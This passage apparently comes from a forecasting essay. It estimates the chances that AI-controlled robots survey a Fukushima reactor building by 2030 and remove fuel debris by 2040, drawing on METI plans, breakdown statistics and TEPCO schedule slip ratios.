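Easy tests and overrated partial skills are also hard to separate as causes of the missed forecasts, because demonstrations often show part of a job in a convenient place. To measure each effect, a team would have to test the same robot on single steps and on the complete job, and run both tests on a prepared course and in a damaged building.

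## Making a forecast now: AI-controlled robots for the Fukushima clean-up

*AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026) reported on 30 August 2026 that the Japanese government and TEPCO would launch a consortium to use AI-controlled robots at the plant. The plan has a large budget but few dates, so a forecaster has to turn it into checkable claims before estimating anything.

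### What the government and TEPCO plan

The Japanese government calls the technology "physical AI", meaning AI that perceives its surroundings and acts in them by controlling a machine. According to Kim, who summarises Nikkei's report, the government and TEPCO want to found the consortium by the end of 2026 to exchange ideas on using physical AI in the clean-up. They expect AI start-ups, manufacturers and universities to join.

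In a July presentation, METI grouped the possible uses under seeing, entering and gripping. A drone would fly through a building by itself. A ground robot would explore unsurveyed areas and record images, temperatures and radiation. An arm would cut up pipes and remove the pieces. All three uses would help TEPCO prepare for large-scale debris removal, but none involves picking up the debris itself.

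One project began before the consortium. METI's *2026年度廃炉研究開発計画（一件一葉）* (2026), a research plan published in February, describes a robot, probably four-legged, that would walk from outside the entrance of a reactor building to highly radioactive spots on the first floor, measure the dose rate and walk back. By March 2027 the developers are due to have built a virtual copy of the building from laser scans and trained the robot's software in it. In the following fiscal year they are due to move the software to a real robot and test it in a mock-up. METI gives no date for entering the real building because the project is meant to find out whether such a robot could work there.

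METI's *2026年度廃炉研究開発の各プロジェクト概要* (2026) gives two reasons for wanting more autonomy. Remote work depends heavily on skilled operators, who are hard to recruit and replace, and people still prepare the missions on site, which exposes them to radiation.

In June, the robotics start-up Kufusha announced that it and five other organisations had won the subsidy for the walking robot. Kufusha will assemble the system and run the field trials, and JAEA will provide nuclear expertise and test facilities. Three smaller companies and a University of Tokyo laboratory that works on flying robots will contribute experience with scan data, simulation and three-dimensional models.

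METI plans to budget about ¥400 billion (roughly $2.5 billion) for related work, according to Kim. That is more than 130 times what Japan spent on its six working robots after the Tokaimura accident, and about 5% of the ministry's planned request for fiscal 2027, which Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* puts at ¥7.7 trillion. A sum that large probably covers physical AI in many industries, so a forecaster should not treat it as money for Fukushima.

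### Two claims that events can check

In both claims, "AI-controlled" means that software trained on data chooses the robot's movements from live sensor readings. TEPCO's 22-metre arm would not qualify, because it follows movements that engineers programmed in advance. TEPCO or the government must also publish enough detail to show what a person did and what the software did.

1. The easy claim: by 31 December 2030, an AI-controlled robot surveys part of the first floor of the Unit 1, 2 or 3 reactor building. It starts outside the entrance, measures the dose rate at least 20 metres inside and comes back out. It may walk, drive or fly. People may carry it to the entrance, choose its destination and stop it, but nobody steers it.
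2. The hard claim: by 31 December 2040, AI-controlled robots have removed a total of 100 kilograms of fuel debris from the three reactors. Operators may choose targets and approve movements, but debris counts only if the software controlled the tool that collected it.

One hundred kilograms is about 0.01% of the debris, but more than 100,000 times what TEPCO has removed so far. A forecaster setting a threshold like this should check the figure for the amount already removed. METI gives the weight of the first sample as 0.693 gram, while Jiji Press' *TEPCO Unveils New Robot Arm for Nuclear Debris Removal* (2026) gives 0.9 milligram for each of the first two, which is too low by a factor of several hundred.

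Comparable cases support the easy claim. TEPCO sent a Spot and a PackBot into one of the damaged reactor buildings in August 2025, according to The Star's *Robots deployed for Fukushima radioactive debris removal* (2025). People controlled both remotely, so only the autonomy would be new. Autonomy could also let robots keep working without a signal. In March 2026, TEPCO flew small drones inside Unit 3's containment vessel but had to cut short a planned full circuit because of poor communications, according to World Nuclear News' *Mini drones used to explore Fukushima 3 reactor*.

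The hard claim has no close precedent. Perhaps the nearest is the removal of sandbags that TEPCO had left in the basements of two other buildings, where they absorbed contaminated water after the accident. AFP's *Robots to retrieve radioactive sandbags at Fukushima plant* (2025) reports dose rates of up to 4.4 sieverts an hour at the bags' surface. In March 2025 a TEPCO spokesman expected robots to start moving them within about a week. A gripper can lift a bag whole, but some of the debris is stuck to the floor and will have to be cut loose.

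### Multiplying the stages

The survey in the easy claim has about eight stages. The robot has to pass through the entrance, work out where it is, cross hoses and rubble, get around obstacles, reach the right spot, take the reading, find its way back and leave. If each stage has a 90% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole mission's chance of success is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

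Retries improve the chance of success, but only if the robot is still able to try again after a failure. The table's last column assumes that the robot can retry each stage once, unless the failure leaves it stuck or fallen, as half of all failures are assumed to do.

| Chance of each stage | All eight stages, no retries | All eight stages, with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 43% | 64% |
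| 95% | 66% | 81% |
| 99% | 92% | 96% |

A person can also rescue a failed stage. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tightens bolts on pipes, where a badly aligned bolt spoils every later step. An operator checks each step before the software starts the next one, and takes over by remote control if something goes wrong. The team tested this with misaligned parts, a wrong estimate of the bolt's position and a broken bolt driver.

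Such a rescue could keep a job at Fukushima from failing, but the easy claim would still fail because it allows no steering. The rescue would only slightly reduce the chance that the hard claim comes true, because the robot could go on to collect other debris by itself.

People also fail at jobs with several stages. In a study that Pagliara and colleagues cite, 67.6% of participants made a mistake while tightening five bolts with a calibrated wrench. If the mistakes were independent, participants tightened each bolt correctly about 80% of the time. So a forecaster who expects a robot to succeed at 99% of the stages is sometimes expecting more than people achieve.

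Failures at different stages often have the same cause. Mist, for example, makes it harder for a robot to find its way both in and out. Suppose a forecaster thinks a building is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of success at each stage, or difficult, with an 81% chance. The average for each stage is still 90%, but the chance of completing all eight stages is 92% in the easy building and 19% in the difficult one. The average of those two is 55%, compared with 43% if the stages were independent.

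Linked failures therefore make a single mission more likely to succeed than simple multiplication suggests, but they make repeated attempts less useful. Five attempts with a 43% chance each give a 94% chance of at least one success if failures are independent, but only 82% if they are linked, because a robot that has failed four times is probably in the difficult building.

### Adding breakdowns

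The robot can also break down for reasons unrelated to the stage it is attempting. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reviewed 13 studies of ground robots used in search and rescue and in urban military operations. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. If breakdowns happen randomly at a constant rate, the chance of a mission of t hours without a breakdown is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time between failures. For a four-hour mission, that chance is 51% if m is 6 hours and 82% if m is 20.

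Two-thirds of the failures in two of the studies were repairable in the field. Inside a reactor building nobody can reach the robot safely, so a fault that would delay a rescue team by ten minutes could end the mission. The most common sources of physical failures were control systems and tools such as arms and grippers. Better software might reduce the control faults, but not the worn or broken tools.

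These figures are more than 20 years old, and current robots are probably more reliable. A forecaster can use a robot's operating log to estimate how much more reliable it is. If the robot has run for T hours without a failure, m is very likely to be at least T ÷ 3. Showing that the average time between failures is over 100 hours would therefore take about 300 hours without a failure, so a few perfect demonstrations are very weak evidence of reliability.

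The survey should take about an hour. If the robot averages 6 to 20 hours between failures, it would get through 85% to 95% of one-hour missions without breaking down. Multiplying a value of 90% from that range by the 43% chance of completing all eight stages gives a 39% chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Debris removal takes much longer, so the robot will break down and repair time matters more. Suppose a robot collects one kilogram per working hour and breaks down every 20 hours. Collecting 100 kilograms takes five 20-hour periods of work, with four repairs in between. If each repair takes two weeks, the job takes about two months. If each repair takes nine weeks, roughly the minimum delay from the jammed brake on the 22-metre arm, the job takes eight and a half months.

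The rate of one kilogram an hour is an assumption, since nobody has collected debris at Fukushima in large quantities. At 100 grams an hour, the robot would need 50 periods of work and almost two years, even if each repair took only two weeks.

### Slip ratios from the roadmap

Each slip ratio in the table is the time taken divided by the time planned in the original roadmap of December 2011, or in the 2019 revision where noted.

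| Milestone | Years planned | Years taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start emptying the Unit 4 pool | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Start removing debris, as a trial | 10.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Start emptying the Unit 2 pool | 10.0 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| Start emptying the Unit 1 pool | 10.0 | 15.3 or more | At least 1.5 |
| Start removing debris, as a trial (2019 plan) | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Start emptying the Unit 3 pool | 3.0 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
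| Start removing debris on a large scale | 10.0 | 25.3 or more | At least 2.5 |
| Robotic arm enters Unit 2 (2019 plan) | 2.0 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The median of these eight ratios is about 1.9. The ratios are not independent, because two rows describe the same trial and TEPCO had planned to use the arm for it. Schedules have also slipped over much shorter periods. In February 2026, Jiji Press reported that TEPCO expected to make its third attempt to collect debris that autumn. The arm went in that October, but TEPCO now expects to collect debris in 2027.

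To apply the ratios to the easy claim, the forecaster needs a planned date for entering a real building, but METI does not give one. If TEPCO takes one year after the mock-up tests, the robot would go in by March 2029, 3.1 years after METI published the plan. A slip ratio of 1.9 moves that to early 2032, after the claim's deadline at the end of 2030. Meeting that deadline requires a ratio of no more than 1.6. Three of the eight ratios are clearly below that, and the one for the Unit 1 pool might be. This suggests a chance of about 40% that TEPCO will try the survey in time.

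The answer depends heavily on the assumed extra year. If TEPCO instead planned to take two years after the mock-up tests, the deadline would allow a ratio of only 1.2, and just one of the eight milestones had a ratio that low.

TEPCO's July 2025 plan gives fiscal 2037 as the earliest start for large-scale debris removal, almost 12 years after the announcement. Applying a slip ratio of 1.9 to that interval would move the start to about 2047. According to METI, crews must first clear obstacles, remove or shield highly radioactive equipment and install the machinery for removing the debris. Machines working from above would then break the debris into small pieces and lower it through the hole in the bottom of the pressure vessel, and other machines would collect it from the side.

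### A number for the easy claim

The claim comes true if TEPCO tries the survey in time, at least one attempt succeeds and someone publishes the evidence. With a 39% chance per attempt, three independent attempts would give a 77% chance of at least one success. Failures in the same building are linked, so 70% is more reasonable. Multiplying that by the 40% chance, from the slip ratios, that TEPCO tries in time and by a 90% chance of publication gives about 25%.

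That estimate treats the project as if it were an average Fukushima milestone with 20-year-old hardware. There are four reasons to raise it:

- The job is easier than most of the milestones in the table. TEPCO already sends remotely controlled robots into these buildings, and the survey needs no large crane or 4.6-tonne arm.
- Software trained in simulation copes better with small errors in footing than the software of 2015. If that raises the chance of each stage from 90% to 95%, and breakdowns become half as likely, one attempt has a 63% chance instead of 39%.
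- Robots have become cheaper, as the price of 1X's household humanoid suggests, so TEPCO could keep spares and afford five attempts instead of three.
- AI tools can speed up the engineering by writing software, building the virtual reactor and checking designs. They cannot do much about the time TEPCO takes to approve a mission or train its staff.

NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／触覚‐動作統合に基づく環境適応型フィジカルAIの研究開発」公募説明資料* (2026), a call for research proposals, says that learned control systems still cope badly with changed surroundings and unfamiliar tasks. It adds that objects slip, shift and vary so much that robots cannot work steadily by vision alone. These problems matter more for gripping than for a survey, in which the robot mostly has to walk and measure.

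| Input | Past record only | Best estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO tries the survey in time | 40% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 70% | 85% | 70% | 95% |
| TEPCO or the government publishes the evidence | 90% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| The easy claim comes true | 25% | 57% | 28% | 81% |

The adjustments more than double the probability, mostly because of timing. Changing only the chance that an attempt succeeds raises the probability from 25% to 31%, while changing only the chance that TEPCO tries in time raises it to 47%. A forecaster with another hour for research should therefore spend it finding out when TEPCO plans to let the robot in rather than watching videos of how well it walks.

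Everything here except the slip ratios and the arithmetic is judgement. The low column combines all the pessimistic guesses and the high column all the optimistic ones, so the truth is more likely to lie towards the middle.

### Are past misses still a guide?

The hard claim is about what robots will do 14 years from now, and AI may change so much by then that the roadmap's record no longer applies. Current plans and forecasts for humanoids and other robots differ on how fast that change will happen.

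One of the most specific plans is NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*, a project to build a Japanese two-legged humanoid for factories and warehouses, controlled by a vision-language-action model. The developers aim for success rates of 75% and 60%, apparently on two kinds of task, by August 2027, rising to 90% and 75% by September 2029. They plan to start selling the robot in fiscal 2030.

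By 2029 they also want to have 150,000 hours of recordings from 200 robots, compared with the roughly 400 hours from homes that Physical Intelligence used in 2025. If more data helps as much as the developers hope, robots could improve quickly. But even if robots reach the 2029 target of 90%, they would complete a job of eight independent tasks only 43% of the time, and a factory is a much easier place to work than a melted reactor. These targets are programme goals rather than forecasts.

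Some companies say what they hope robots will do without saying when. In July 2026 the chip designer Nvidia, the technology company Fujitsu and three large makers of industrial robots announced a joint push into physical AI. Kageyama (2026), in *Fujitsu and leading Japanese robotics companies to use Nvidia technology*, reports that they hoped AI-controlled robots would ease Japan's labour shortage and help to care for elderly people living alone. They promised a first phase of the collaboration later in 2026 but did not say when the robots would enter daily life, so nobody can score that hope as a forecast.

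Independent forecasters also disagree. Brooks expects humanoid robots' hands to stay clumsy beyond 2036, while robots easily exceeded Holson's forecast for household tasks. A robot can scoop up or cut debris without a humanlike hand, so Brooks's forecast counts less against the hard claim than it seems to.

The case for ignoring past misses is strongest where software caused the delay. A team that can retrain a robot in a virtual copy of the site may solve in days a problem that used to take months. METI also wants robots to do some of the surveying and pipe removal that must come before large-scale debris removal. If they work well by the early 2030s, they could shorten the preparations that have put Fukushima behind schedule.

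But better software would not have prevented many of the past delays, such as those to clear rubble or replace faulty parts in the 22-metre arm. METI also warns that much about the inside of the containment vessels is still uncertain, so the plans for removing the debris may change again.

### A number for the hard claim

These arguments do not settle the question, so the forecast for the hard claim uses two scenarios. In one, work at Fukushima continues at roughly its past pace, with somewhat better robots. In the other, AI greatly speeds up both the engineering and the work inside the buildings.

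| Input | Past pace | Much faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO starts removing debris in quantity by the end of 2039 | 20% | 70% |
| Machines remove 100 kilograms by the end of 2040 | 75% | 90% |
| AI, not an operator or a fixed program, controls the collection of that much | 40% | 80% |
| TEPCO or the government publishes the evidence | 90% | 90% |
| The hard claim comes true | 5% | 45% |

The first input matters most. Starting by the end of 2039 requires a slip ratio of no more than about 1.2, which one of the eight milestones achieved. The table uses 20% for the past pace, slightly more than one in eight, because TEPCO might reach 100 kilograms through smaller-scale work at Unit 2 without waiting for the large equipment at Unit 3.

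The third input is the hardest to estimate. METI's research plan includes a system to collect loose grains of debris continuously from the bottom of the containment vessel. Such a system might work more like a dredger or a conveyor than an AI-controlled robot. In that case, TEPCO could remove many tonnes of debris and the claim would still be false.

If the faster scenario has a 30% chance, the overall forecast is 17%. With a 10% chance the forecast would be 9%, and with a 50% chance it would be 25%. The other inputs are uncertain too, so a reasonable range is about 5% to 35%.

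Averaging each input across the two scenarios before multiplying would give a different answer, 13%, because that method ignores the links between the inputs. If AI progresses fast enough to bring the start forward, it will probably also be good enough to control the tools.

### What should change these numbers

Several events over the next few years should move the forecasts:

- TEPCO sets a date for an autonomous survey in a real reactor building. That would raise the chance of a timely attempt from 75% to about 90%, and the easy claim from 57% to 69%.
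- The mock-up tests slip by a year or more beyond March 2028. The chance of a timely attempt would fall to perhaps 40%, and the easy claim to 31%.
- The developers publish all their mock-up runs, including failures. If the robot finished 19 of 20 without help, the chance that at least one real attempt succeeds might rise to 95%, and the easy claim to 64%.
- The 22-metre arm collects a few grams of debris in 2027. This should hardly change the hard claim, because the arm uses programmed movements and the amount is tiny. Several months of work without a long repair would be better news.
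- The government founds the consortium. The founding alone should change neither forecast much, since its first purpose is to exchange ideas. An order for a particular machine, with a delivery date, would be much stronger evidence.

Progress at Unit 3 can also show which scenario is closer to the truth. Suppose that the preparations have an 80% chance of being on schedule at the end of 2030 in the faster scenario, and a 30% chance at the past pace. If they are on schedule, the probability of the faster scenario rises from 30% to 53%:

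(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.53

The probability of the hard claim would then rise from 17% to about 27%, even before the forecaster raised the chance of a timely start within each scenario. If the preparations were behind schedule, the probability of the faster scenario would fall to 11% and that of the hard claim to about 10%.
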